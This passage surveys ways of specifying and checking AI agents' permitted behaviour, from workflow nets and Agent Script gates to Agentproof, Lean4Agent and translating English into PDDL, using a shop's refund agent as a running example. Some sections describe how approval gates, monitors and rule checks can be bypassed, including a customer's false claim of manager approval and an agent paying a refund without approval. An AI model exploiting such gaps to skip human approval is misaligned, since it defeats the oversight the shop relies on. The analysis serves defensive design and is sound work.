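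A later version can learn methods with compound subtasks. In *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026) had a model solve tiny practice problems, kept the solutions that a program had verified, and taught the planner their parts from simple to complex. Without this training, the planner failed on medium and large problems in two of the four domains tested, because the model sometimes proposed steps that were "locally valid but globally flawed" and the planner used up its 30 queries looking for the mistake. With training, it could reuse methods from the tiny problems on large ones. Practice problems chosen by an expert worked best and removed the need for further queries, but they took considerable expertise to design.

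Better models will make methods easier to write, but there will still need to be a rule for who may add them. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* that an HTN doesn't by itself determine whether a decomposition that an untrusted agent proposes during a run is authorised. If the shop's agent could add a method for `pay` without approval, it could make almost any sequence of payments follow from the network. A manager who can read the methods could review each one the agent proposes before the agent uses it, which is less work than writing them all.

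The shop could also let the planner insert actions that no method includes. This makes plan existence decidable and requires fewer methods, but the network would then specify only what a run must contain, so it could no longer rule out opening order 612.

Another compromise is to fix the hierarchy and leave some of the leaves in prose, as in NormCode, a workflow language by Guan and colleagues. Each step has a number such as 1.2.3 and a list of the inputs it may use, but its content can be an ordinary instruction to a language model. The shop could add a step that decides how generous to be, using only the price and the number of days the parcel was late. An auditor would know where the agent used its judgement and on what information, though no program could check the result. Guan and colleagues tested NormCode on addition problems and on running its own compiler, so its value to an auditor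 remains to be shown.

The objection carries limited weight for the refund agent, because the shop already has a refund procedure and a last method could pass any unforeseen request to a colleague, much as instruction 6 intends. But an agent that writes software or researches a question meets new kinds of subtask in almost every run, and if it had to hand over each of them, its owner would do most of the work.

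## Workflow languages for business processes and AI agents

Planners assemble a run from actions or methods, whereas a workflow's author specifies the permitted paths directly. Companies have written their procedures as workflows for decades, so researchers have had time to identify what can go wrong in them and measure how often it does.

### Workflow nets and soundness

Much of the theory uses Petri nets, a notation in which tokens move between places. A step can happen only if every place leading into it holds a token. When it happens, it takes one token from each of those places and puts one in every place it leads to. A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place and one end place, in which every step and every other place lies on a path from start to end. Each run begins with a single token in the start place.

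The shop might begin with this draft:

```
Step                  Takes a token from    Puts a token in
verify                start                 verified
look up               verified              opened
refund, small         opened                paid
ask approval → yes    opened                approved
ask approval → no     opened                refused
refund, large         approved              paid
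message               paid                  end
```

For the coffee machine, the token moves from `start` to `verified` to `opened`. If the manager agrees, it continues through `approved` and `paid` to `end`. If she refuses, it moves to `refused`. No step leads out of that state, so the run deadlocks and the customer never gets an answer.

The standard test for such mistakes is soundness, which the Dutch computer scientist Wil van der Aalst introduced in the 1990s. A workflow net is sound if it meets three conditions:

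1. Whatever has happened so far, the run can still reach the end place.
2. When a token reaches the end place, no tokens remain anywhere else.
3. Every step occurs in at least one possible run.

The draft fails condition 1. Strictly speaking, it isn't a workflow net either, because no path leads from `refused` to the end. The shop can make the net sound by adding a step called *message refusal*, which moves the token from `refused` to `end`.

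Other mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose the shop wants a colleague to inspect the returned machine while the manager is deciding, and replaces the part for large refunds with this:

```
Step                  Takes tokens from       Puts tokens in
begin checks          opened                  to approve, to inspect
ask approval → yes    to approve              approved
ask approval → no     to approve              refused
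inspect               to inspect              inspected
refund, large         approved, inspected     paid
message refusal       refused                 end
```

Every place now leads to the end. But if the manager refuses, the refusal message closes the case while a token still sits in `to inspect` or `inspected`, which breaks condition 2. The colleague may spend an hour inspecting a machine for a request that has already been refused. A step that needed both an approval and a refusal would break condition 3, since no run produces both.

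A program can always decide whether a workflow net is sound, though this takes impractically long for some nets. Checking soundness takes only polynomial time for free-choice nets, which include all the shop's drafts. In a free-choice net, steps that compete for a token have exactly the same input places.

The test is easy to apply because it requires no knowledge of refunds, but this also limits what it can detect. The net contains no prices, so the agent could send the €140 payment through *refund, small*. A workflow that paid every customer without asking anyone would also be sound.

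### BPMN, BPEL and YAWL

Companies mostly use BPMN, a standard notation for process diagrams, and rarely draw Petri nets. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) attributes BPMN's popularity in regulated industries to diagrams that both domain experts and engineers can read. Experiments test how well people understand such diagrams. Other workflow languages include BPEL, an XML language for processes that call web services, and YAWL, a research language that grew out of Petri nets.

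Researchers compare such languages by the workflow patterns they support. These patterns are recurring situations, such as running two branches in parallel or undoing work after an error. The deferred choice pattern lets outside events determine which branch runs. For example, the shop might wait for either the manager's answer or the customer's withdrawal of the complaint, whichever comes first. The cancellation pattern would solve the problem of the abandoned inspection, because the refusal could remove any tokens left in the other branch.

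| Language | What it can express | How exact its meaning is |
|---|---|---|
| BPMN | Most common patterns, including deferred choice, cancellation and jumps back to any earlier step | The standard describes behaviour in prose; researchers have formalised large parts of it |
| BPEL | Parallel branches, deferred choice and nested loops, but no free jumps back; tasks for people need an extension | The grammar is strict, but the standard describes behaviour in prose |
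| YAWL | Nearly all of the original catalogue of patterns, which its designers set out to cover | It has had a formal definition from the start |

The prose definitions matter most in difficult cases. If some refunds need an approval, some need an inspection and some need both, the workflow needs a join that waits for every active branch. The software has to analyse the rest of the diagram to determine whether another token can still arrive, and two products may do this differently. An auditor reading a BPMN diagram may therefore need to know which product ran it, as with behaviour trees.

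### Errors in industrial workflows

The best-known count of errors in process models comes from *A quantitative analysis of faulty EPCs in the SAP reference model*. Its subject is a collection of more than 600 process models that the software company SAP published as templates for its customers. The models are event-driven process chains (EPCs), an older type of diagram. Researchers translated them automatically into YAWL and checked them with a verification program. At least 34 models, or 5.6%, contained errors, and more complex models were more likely to contain them. A company's own drafts may well be worse, since these were templates published by a major vendor.

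*An Empirical Study of Error Patterns in Industrial Business Process Models* examined BPMN diagrams from several industries. The most common drawing mistakes were tasks with several incoming or outgoing arrows and elements that weren't connected properly. These were frequent in retail and logistics and much rarer in insurance and healthcare. A statistical model based on a diagram's size and how densely its parts were connected classified 97.6% of cases correctly. How good this accuracy is depends on how many diagrams contained errors. In the SAP collection, labeling every model error-free would have been correct for up to 94.4% of them.

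When a faulty diagram reaches a dead end, an employee can improvise, for instance by phoning the customer, but software that executes the diagram will stop. Errors that a company has tolerated for years may therefore start to matter once an agent runs the process.

### Comparing a log with a workflow

Soundness concerns the workflow alone. To find out whether an agent followed it, an auditor can use conformance checking, which compares the workflow with the agent's log. The most informative method is alignment, in which a program looks for the complete run of the workflow closest to the log and marks each point where one contains a step that the other lacks.

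The program first has to label the €140 payment as a large refund. Without that label, the bookkeeper's log would match the path for small refunds perfectly. With it, the best alignment to the repaired workflow (without the inspection) is:

| Log | Workflow |
|---|---|
| verify | verify |
| look up | look up |
| (nothing) | ask approval → yes |
| refund, large | refund, large |
| message | message |

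If each mismatch counts as 1, this alignment has a total of 1. Another explanation is that the manager refused and the agent paid anyway. The log would then lack two steps, the refusal and the message about it, and contain two that don't belong on that path, the payment and the ordinary message, for a total of 4. The program reports the explanation with the lower total, which may not be the true one. An auditor should use it to find where the log and the workflow differ.

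Analysts often turn the cost into a fitness score by comparing it with the cost if nothing had matched. The log has four steps and so does the shortest complete run of the workflow, so the score is:

```
fitness = 1 − 1 / (4 + 4) = 0.875
```

An agent that got the approval but forgot the final message would also score 0.875, so a manager who looks only at average fitness couldn't tell it from one that paid without approval. The shop can give an unapproved payment a higher penalty, but it has to decide how much worse that is than a missing message.

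A temporal-logic monitor detects that a rule failed, but alignment also reconstructs the run that should have happened. To use alignment, the auditor needs a model of the whole process rather than a few rules.

### Agent Script

In an agent's workflow, some steps are calls to a language model, so the author also has to choose which decisions to leave to it. Salesforce's *Agent Script* presents a language for making that choice separately for each decision. The company open-sourced it in April 2026. Here is part of how the shop might use it:

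```
reasoning:
   instructions: ->
      if not @variables.verified:
         | Find out who the customer is and check it.
      else:
         | Sort out the refund.
         | Be generous if the parcel was very late.
   actions:
      refund_large: @actions.Pay_Refund
         available when @variables.approved
         with item=@variables.item
         with amount=@variables.price
         with reason=...
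```

Lines that begin with a vertical bar are ordinary prose for the model. The software evaluates the `if` and `else` lines itself, so before the identity check the prompt doesn't include the sentence about generosity. `available when` keeps `refund_large` off the model's list of tools until the variable `approved` is true. The item and the amount come from variables set by earlier tool calls, while the three dots let the model fill in the reason from the conversation. After every tool call, the software evaluates the conditions again and rebuilds the prompt and the list of tools.

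With this gate, the agent could not have paid the €140 through `refund_large` even if it believed the customer's story about Ana. A tester can confirm this without running a model, because the variables' values determine which tools the model gets.

The gates have to fit the arguments, though, because the software checks a gate before the model chooses the arguments. If the shop wrote `amount=...`, the model could request any amount once the gate was open. One of Salesforce's own examples, a product-returns agent shown in three versions from fully scripted to mostly free, has a similar gap. In the freest version, looking up an order sets a variable that records whether the order is eligible for return, and this opens the tool that issues returns. The model then supplies the order number, so it could look up an eligible order and issue a return for a different one by the same customer, unless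 the program behind the tool checks eligibility again. A reviewer of this agent would have to check where each argument comes from as well as the gates, although Salesforce suggests that checking the gates is enough to check the rules.

According to ben Izzy, in *Agentforce’s Agent Script*, early versions of Salesforce's agents relied heavily on prompts such as "do X, then Y, then Z", which became hard to trust when they controlled security or critical operations. Shrivastava (2026), in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*, promises that critical logic now runs reliably every time. Both work for Salesforce, and neither offers measurements. The promise is plausible for the gates, which an ordinary program evaluates, but it doesn't extend to the sentences after the vertical bars.

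An outsider can read, check and compile an Agent Script file with the open-source tools, but only Salesforce's software can run it. An auditor therefore has to either trust that this software enforced the gates during a particular run or examine the log.

### Prompt Declaration Language and Open Agent Specification

IBM's Prompt Declaration Language (PDL) puts an agent's prompts, model calls, loops and program code into one file. Developers can specify the form a model's answer must take, such as a list of tool names with arguments, and the software checks each answer against it. *Representing Prompting Patterns with PDL* (Vaziri, Mandel and colleagues, 2025) describes using PDL to rebuild an agent that handles IT compliance tasks. With a small IBM model, the success rate rose fourfold, and the share of tests in which the agent never called a tool fell from 53.5% to 35.4%. With GPT-4o, that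 share fell from 22.4% to 2.4%.

Those gains came from a redesign. Small models often garbled their tool requests when they had to write a thought and a request in the same answer, so the developers split the task into two model calls and added a program that repairs common formatting errors. PDL made the redesign easier, but it could have been written in another language. PDL helps auditors by keeping all the prompts in one place. However, a PDL file can contain arbitrary Python code, so no program can determine in general what a file permits.

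Oracle's Open Agent Specification excludes such code. A file describes each tool but doesn't contain its code, and a workflow has separate arrows for the order of steps and for the data that passes between them. In the refund workflow, one arrow would show that *refund* follows *ask approval*, and another would show that the amount comes from *look up*. An auditor still has to watch for overwriting, because if several steps feed the same input, the workflow uses the value from the most recent one.

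The specification is meant to let a developer write an agent once and run it on any framework, the software that executes agents. In *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)*, Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025) ran one agent on four frameworks, using GPT-4.1 and the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent completed 62.5% of tasks on CrewAI, 64.7% on Oracle's WayFlow, 71.5% on LangGraph and 73.5% on AutoGen. The share of tasks it would complete four times out of four ranged from 38.6% to 52.6% across the frameworks.

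A gap of 11 percentage points is large for what is supposed to be the same agent, although Amini and colleagues conclude that the agent's behaviour was consistent. They attribute such differences to the frameworks, which add their own instructions to the author's prompt and request tools in different ways. The file therefore doesn't contain all of the agent's instructions, and an auditor would also need the final prompt that the framework sent to the model.

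### Limiting what each step sees

In an ordinary agent loop, the customer's claim that Ana approved the refund stays in the prompt and can influence every later decision. NormCode, which Guan and colleagues published in December 2025, prevents this because each step sees only its declared inputs. In its notation, the step that decides how generous to be might look like this:

```
<- refund share
    <= decide how generous to be
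    <- price
    <- days late
```

The lines are read from the bottom up. The decision takes the price and the delay as inputs and produces the share of the price to refund. The model that makes this decision never receives the complaint, so nothing the customer wrote can influence it directly.

NormCode also separates steps that call a model from steps that only move data, such as collecting items into a list, picking one out or repeating a step for each item. Ordinary code runs the data steps, so they give the same result every time. If a refund was wrong, an auditor could first check the few steps that call a model.

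Isolation can't keep out every false claim, because some step has to read the complaint. If that step produces the summary "late, leaking, approved by Ana", later steps receive the false claim as a declared input. Isolation also works against instruction 6, because a model given only a price and a number of days can't detect that something seems wrong with the customer's story.

The evaluation of NormCode is limited. In the addition test, a plan of about 25 steps achieved 100% accuracy on numbers of up to 150 digits in various bases. But the plan produced ordinary Python code to do the arithmetic, so the result reveals little about how reliably models perform isolated steps. In the compiler test, NormCode executed a plan of about 50 steps. Guan and colleagues left for later both comparisons with ordinary prompting and studies with lawyers or doctors. They also warn that their compiler checks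 a plan's structure, not whether the plan does what its author intended.

### Checking an agent's workflow before it runs

Many developers already build agents as graphs of steps, so a program can check an agent for mistakes before it runs. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the graph from an agent written for LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit. The tool then checks, among other things, that the exit is reachable, that no step is a dead end and that the workflow includes a person. When a check fails, the tool prints a path that leads to the problem. In an agent that sorted email, for example, the developer had forgotten to connect the step that drafts normal-priority replies to the step that sends them. A test would have missed this unless it included a normal-priority email.

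Of 18 workflows, five had structural defects and ten failed a policy that required a human approval step. These figures don't show how common such defects are, because Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included faults. They also concede that some of the ten handled low-risk tasks that may not need human approval. The workflow graphs had 5 to 12 steps, few enough for a developer to check by eye, although the tool could check a 5,000-step graph in about a tenth of a second.

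The basic approval check only tests whether the graph contains a human step. A stricter version deletes all the human steps and searches for a remaining path to a sensitive tool. If the shop listed *refund, large* as sensitive and the search still reached it, the agent could bypass the manager. This works only if the tool recognises the manager's step as human. For LangGraph, it looks for "human" in the step's name, so it would misclassify a step called `manager_approval` as a model call. The tool also treats every run as a single path, even where branches run in parallel, so it would not detect the abandoned inspection.

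Agentproof can also check rules about order, by following every path through the graph while running an automaton for the rule. This can raise false alarms about paths that never occur in practice. A more serious problem is that the rules may not mean what their names suggest. One of the 15 example rules, "Deploy approval", has the form "if *deploy* occurs, then *approve* must follow", so it requires approval after the software has gone live. The automaton, as Xavier and colleagues define it, registers a breach only if a second deployment happens before any approval. If the shop used the same rule for refunds, the coffee machine payment would pass. The rule language has no operator for the past, so the shop couldn't write "an approval came earlier" and would have to rely on the search for a path that bypasses the manager.

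*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check more than the shape of the graph. Each step gets a precondition and a postcondition, and the system tries to prove that every precondition follows from what earlier steps have established. In one faulty workflow, a step that collected evidence produced a list called `snippets`, but the next step required `passages` with page numbers. This mismatch made the proof fail, although each instruction was reasonable on its own.

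Wang and colleagues had a model write 40 workflows per task type and randomly chose three that passed the check and three that failed. Five models then used them on 50 hard programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers. On average, the models solved 58.3% of the programming problems with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones. On the questions, the difference was 9.1 percentage points. With only three workflows in each group, one unusually bad workflow could account for much of the gap.

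A repair experiment provides more direct evidence, though for a single workflow. In one of the failing programming workflows, steps referred to earlier findings but ran without the conversation history that contained them. After the researchers gave the steps that history, the workflow passed the check, and GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62%. This is the opposite of NormCode's remedy. For the questions about papers, Wang and colleagues counted shared history as a fault, because a model's verdict on one answer could influence its verdict on the next. Whether isolation helps depends on what information a step needs, which the workflow's author has to judge correctly for each step.

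### What a model does inside a step

The proofs in Lean4Agent rest on an assumption called *LLMExec*. If Π is the situation before a step and Π′ the situation after it, the assumption is roughly:

```
if  Π ⊨ precondition  then  Π′ ⊨ postcondition
```

The proof assumes that a model that gets the inputs it needs does its part correctly. Suppose the shop adds a step in which the model reads the conversation and decides whether a manager has approved the refund, with the postcondition "`approved` is true only if a manager agreed". The workflow is sound and passes verification, but the model may still believe the customer's false claim that Ana approved the refund, set `approved` to true and pay.

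This happened in one of Wang and colleagues' cases. In a workflow that had passed the check, GPT-5.2 repaired a symptom of a software bug but missed its cause, and a later step accepted the repair although tests were still failing. The researchers found the error by checking the log against the postconditions. Lean can evaluate some postconditions directly, such as whether a file has the right format. The system uses another language model to evaluate those written only in prose.

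Agentproof has the same limit, since it examines the graph and not the text a model produces. GraphFlow, a workflow system for healthcare, marks this limit in its diagrams by putting model decisions, human decisions and outside systems in separate lanes, and it treats what happens in those lanes as an assumption. Morris and colleagues report that 97.08% of 8,728 runs at three clinics finished, but the prototype didn't yet include the part that proves workflows correct.

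Errors inside steps also add up. If each step in a ten-step workflow succeeds 90% of the time and errors are independent, only about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰) will be free of errors. A better graph raises that figure only if it removes model steps or catches their mistakes.

The shop can remove the step that looks for an approval in the conversation by setting `approved` only from the result of *ask approval*, or by putting a rule engine in front of the payment tool. It can't remove the step that applies "be generous when a parcel was very late", because no tool can determine how generous to be. The model still has to judge that, and someone at the shop will have to read a sample of its decisions.

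## Translating English into a planning language

The shop's owner can write "get a manager's approval first", but she probably can't write PDDL, the language that describes actions by their preconditions and effects. A language model can translate her sentence into PDDL. That would remove much of the work of writing formal instructions, provided the PDDL matches what she meant. No planner or validator can confirm that it does, because the PDDL is all they receive.

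### From a complaint to a plan

Systems that combine a language model with a planner typically work in four steps. For the coffee machine, they would be:

1. A language model reads the shop's domain file and the customer's complaint, and writes a problem file with the starting facts and the goal, `(refunded machine)`.
2. A planner searches for actions that reach the goal and returns *verify*, *look up*, *ask approval*, *refund*.
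3. A validator checks this plan, step by step, against the same two files.
4. A language model explains the plan in prose: "I'll confirm who you are, open your order and ask a manager to approve the refund."

Ordinary programs carry out steps 2 and 3, so anyone with the two files can repeat them. The model can make a mistake in step 1, which changes what the agent does, or in step 4, which changes what people believe it will do.

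The best-known early system of this kind is LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2023. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) credits it with establishing the template in which the model writes the problem file, a classical planner solves it, and a short last step translates the plan into English. An expert supplies the domain file. In *LAPI(S)2*, Musumeci, Drid and colleagues reran LLM+P with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 140 problems from seven standard domains. It produced valid plans for 99% of them when the prompt included worked examples and for 71% when it didn't. Half of that gap came from one domain, about mixing drinks, where the success rate fell from 95% to zero.

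In LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model instead proposes a plan, and a set of external critics tests it. If a critic rejects the plan, it returns the reason and the model tries again. The shop could use a validator as a critic. If the model proposed to refund the €140 straight after opening the order, the validator would report that `(approved machine)` was missing. The critics have to be separate programs for this to work well. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models made their plans worse by criticising them, while sound external verifiers made them better.

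If the model in LLM+P misreads the complaint, the planner produces a valid plan for the wrong problem. In LLM-Modulo, a critic can catch a bad plan proposed by the model, but only if someone has already formalised the rule that the plan breaks. The shop could write and review such rules once and take the facts of each case from its order database, whereas LLM+P needs a new translation for every complaint.

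### A translation that passes every check

Suppose the owner gives a model her six instructions and asks for the whole domain file. The model writes this for the refund action:

```
(:action refund
  :parameters   (?c - customer ?o - order ?i - item)
  :precondition (and (verified ?c) (placed ?c ?o)
                     (opened ?o) (part-of ?i ?o)
                     (not (refunded ?i)))
  :effect       (refunded ?i))
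```

The line that required an approval for large items is missing. The file is still grammatical, and the planner quickly finds a plan: *verify*, *look up*, *refund*. The validator accepts the plan because it tests it against the file that lacks the rule. The model then accurately describes the three steps, which are the same ones the bookkeeper found in the log.

This result can occur even when the domain file is correct. If the model leaves `(large machine)` out of the problem file, the approval rule in the domain file never applies.

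Both translations are grammatically correct, since a parser accepts them, but they are semantically incorrect because neither means what the owner's sentences meant. Many researchers also test whether a planner can solve the task, but this doesn't reliably show whether a translation preserves the meaning. Deleting a precondition never makes a solvable task unsolvable, so a translation that drops the shop's rules is at least as likely to pass as one that keeps them.

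Models seem to have particular trouble with preconditions. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu had nine models from 2025 generate about 100 domain files using three methods. After up to three rounds of corrections, between 87% and 93% of the files were valid, depending on the method. Their preconditions matched the reference files less closely than any other part did. Tantakoun and colleagues suspect that people usually state what an action does but leave its conditions implicit.

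They measured the match with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's conditions that are right) and recall (the share of the right conditions that the model included):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Average F1 scores for preconditions were between 57% and 64%. The shop's refund action should have six preconditions. The faulty version has five, all correct, so its precision is 1, its recall is 5/6 and its F1 score is 91%. That is well above the averages, but this version lets the agent refund any amount without asking anyone.

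In the same tests, models used PDDL's more advanced constructs, such as conditions on all objects of a kind, only when the prompt explicitly mentioned them. The `imply` in the shop's approval rule is one of these constructs. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, a position paper from IBM, Katz, Kokel and colleagues observe that most translation systems check the syntax with VAL, while missing preconditions and unintended side effects are "rarely addressed".

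### Planetarium's equivalence test

To count semantic errors, researchers need to decide when two files describe the same task. Comparing the text isn't enough, because one file may call the coffee machine `machine` and another `item1`. One file may also have the goal `(refunded machine)` while another adds `(approved machine)`. In the shop's correct domain, these goals are equivalent because every permitted refund of the machine comes with an approval.

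Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, built a test that allows for such differences. It compares a generated problem file with a reference file in three steps:

1. It turns each file into a graph. Every object is a point and so is every fact, and labelled lines connect each fact to its objects.
2. It adds to each goal all the facts that must be true whenever the agent reaches that goal. This would add the approval to the shorter of the two goals above.
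3. It looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that turns one graph exactly into the other.

Two files that share a domain file are therefore equivalent if there is some renaming of objects, f, for which:

```
f(starting facts of file 1) = starting facts of file 2
f(goal states of file 1)    = goal states of file 2
```

A file without `(large machine)` fails this test because renaming can't supply the missing fact. Some descriptions leave a choice open. For example, "make a tower of height 3" doesn't specify which blocks to use, so the test accepts any blocks that form the tower.

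Zuo and colleagues used the test on translations of English descriptions of stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model they trained for the task, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, reached 34.2% correct.

People still quote these figures, but they describe models from 2024 and make GPT-4o's understanding look worse than it was. A significant share of the errors came from models that declared types of object, such as `block`, although the domain file had no types. Such a declaration makes the file wrong, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model misunderstood the user. Zuo and colleagues think the models were recalling other versions of these well-known puzzles. When the researchers ignored the types, accuracy rose considerably.

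The shop couldn't use the test on its own translations because someone would first have to write the correct problem file for each complaint, which would make the translation unnecessary. Step 2 also needs separate code for each domain, and Zuo and colleagues wrote it for three.

### Why newer results differ so much

Later studies report results from 31% to 96%, largely because they gave models very different tasks. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked only for the goal, which is a small part of a problem file. Jiang and colleagues asked for whole problem files in their benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench. Tantakoun and colleagues asked for domain files, and Musumeci and colleagues asked for both problem and domain files.

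| Study | What the model wrote | Wording of the English | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Problem file | Templates, some of them vague | Files equivalent to the reference | 24.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Problem file | Templates that list every fact | Average share of facts in common with the reference | 31.5% to 82.8%, after training and feedback |
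| Balyo and colleagues | Goal | Informal requests by employees | Correct goals, or correct refusals | 92% to 96% |
| Tantakoun and colleagues | Domain file | Descriptions of every action and predicate | Average F1 score for preconditions | 57% to 64% |
| Musumeci and colleagues | Both files | Descriptions of standard domains | Plans that ran in a simulator of the true domain | 73% |

The highest scores come from the smallest task, in which models translated only the goal. Balyo and colleagues develop software that tests video games, and they wanted testers to be able to describe a goal in their own words. They gave the models the domain file and a list of objects. Most of the 90 goals came from people who had never used PDDL and hadn't seen the domain file, so the wording was realistic. But half of the goals couldn't be expressed in the given domain, and a model scored a point for each of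 those by saying so, though nobody checked whether its explanation was right.

Recognising goals that the domain cannot express is useful in itself. If the shop asked for a goal that meant "treat this customer generously", the model should answer that the domain has no predicate for generosity. With an early version of the prompt, models invented goals in many such cases. After Balyo and colleagues added examples of why a goal might be inexpressible, each of the six models made only two to four such errors on the 45 impossible goals. That is still an error rate of 4% to 9% on such requests, which a shop that processes ten thousand complaints a month would notice.

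The shop could make its translation task almost as small. Balyo and colleagues take the starting facts from the game instead of having a model write them. Similarly, the shop could have an ordinary program read the price and earlier refunds from the order database and decide whether to add `(large machine)`. The model would then translate only what the customer wants.

A fixed vocabulary also helps. Musumeci and colleagues' system writes the domain file first, then requires the problem file to use the same types and predicates. After repeated corrections, every plan passed the validator, but 27% still failed in the simulator, which followed the true rules. In the worst domain, only 35% ran. The system had even received feedback from the simulator during its corrections. The shop would need a substitute for that feedback, such as a test copy of its payment system.

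The English in NL-PDDL-Bench is easier to translate than what a customer would probably write. Jiang and colleagues generated it from the reference files with templates, so each description lists every object, starting fact and goal. However, they tested small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Training on examples raised one model's overlap with the reference from 52.9% to 82.5% but reduced another's. Because the descriptions were complete and the models small, the results are a poor guide to how a frontier model would handle a vague complaint.

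### What feedback can repair

Most of these systems send error messages back to the model and ask for a corrected file. This is effective at fixing grammar errors. In Tantakoun and colleagues' tests, the simplest of the three methods produced valid domain files 32% of the time on the first attempt and 87% after three corrections.

Feedback is much less effective at correcting errors of meaning. In NL-PDDL-Bench, feedback from the planner raised the generated file's overlap with the reference file by at most 2.3 percentage points, and for one model it lowered the overlap slightly. When the planner finds no plan, that result may lead the model to a missing fact, but the planner can't detect that the file is about the wrong order.

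Feedback can also lead a model to make the wrong correction. Suppose the shop's domain file has the approval rule but no *ask approval* action. The planner will report that nobody can refund the coffee machine. The right correction is to add the action, but deleting the starting fact `(large machine)` also makes the error disappear. Musumeci and colleagues guarded against this by instructing the model not to change the starting facts. Katz and colleagues add that most systems judge each new version without comparing it with the one it replaces, so they can't detect whether a correction introduced a new mistake.

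In a 2026 workshop paper, *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues looked for a stricter test that needs no reference file. Their system accepts a problem file only if it parses, fits the domain file, leads to a plan that VAL accepts, and shows no discrepancy when a language model compares it with the English. Even so, the share of files accepted often differed substantially from the share that matched a reference. Most runs used GPT-4.1 mini both to write the files and to check them, so the check may have repeated misreadings made during writing. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also showed this gap, especially for tasks with numbers and durations. Some mismatches may be harmless, because outside a few domains the comparison with the reference requires the same facts in both files and can reject a sensible alternative.

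### Can models plan without a planner?

The original reason for translating English into PDDL, that language models were bad at planning, is out of date. The title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper on LLM-Modulo began "LLMs Can't Plan". *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new PDDL tasks and checked the answers with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when all meaningful names were replaced with random strings.

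Other comparisons depend heavily on the model, the tasks and the time limit. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, March 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 102 block-stacking problems with a three-minute limit for each. The model solved 63.7% of them, while the planner Fast Downward solved 85.3%. Letting the model try one action at a time in a simulator and see the result raised its score only to 66.7% and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Göbel and colleagues think the simulator helped so little because it showed each new state but left the model to judge whether it was getting closer to the goal.

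*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a stronger model. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 block-stacking problems in an average of 102 seconds, while Fast Downward solved 27.1% within five minutes. The researchers had chosen problems that overload classical planners. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), whose results now include models from 2026, reports that GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 100% of block-stacking tasks in PDDL and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90%. With some other prompts, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 solved none, so how a task is presented can matter more than which model is used.

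These results concern tasks that someone had already formalised. When a task arrives in English, a model can either translate it into PDDL for a planner or write the plan itself. Kagitha, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation*, gave four open models a description of the domain and the problem, along with the names and parameters of the actions. With a single call to the model, neither approach was clearly better. Writing PDDL did better in five of eight comparisons, and writing the plan directly did better in three. With one extra step, the best translation method did better in all eight. Two extra steps helped, revising the PDDL with the planner's feedback and drafting it first in a Python version of PDDL. Drafting it first in ordinary prose made the results worse.

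Translation's success rate also fell less than direct planning's as problems grew larger. In block-stacking problems, the success rate of direct planning halved between 10 and 20 blocks and fell to zero as the number approached 50. Single-call translation lost no more than 20 percentage points over the whole range. A file for 50 blocks is longer than one for 10 but not much harder to write, because the planner does the search.

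This advantage is smaller for stronger models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models with and without a PDDL system on four sets of standard problems. The system substantially improved GPT-5.4, which then solved every task in three of the sets. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of tasks with or without it.

Models are still weak at recognising that a task has no solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in English, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could submit a complete plan. The best agent solved 40% when it had to act step by step and any action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the run. The step-by-step setting was no harder in principle, because the agents could have worked out the whole plan before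 acting. They mostly acted without looking at the current state. Across both settings, the models recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks. The four models included the old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and current models may do better.

The shop will get some impossible requests, such as a customer's demand for a second refund on the same machine. A planner that searches every possibility can prove that no permitted plan exists. A language model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove this, and any plan it does find may break a rule.

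### Correctness or a checkable record

A strong model doesn't need a planner to find the four steps of a coffee machine refund, so the hybrid is useful to the shop mostly for its formal files. An auditor can use them to see which facts and rules a plan relied on, and a validator can test the plan without trusting the model that wrote it. Saraiva and Kirste likewise argue for formal planners in jobs that require guarantees and provenance, a record of where a result came from. They have the model build the task piece by piece through tool calls instead of writing it all at once. The log of those calls could show an auditor whether and when the model marked the machine as large.

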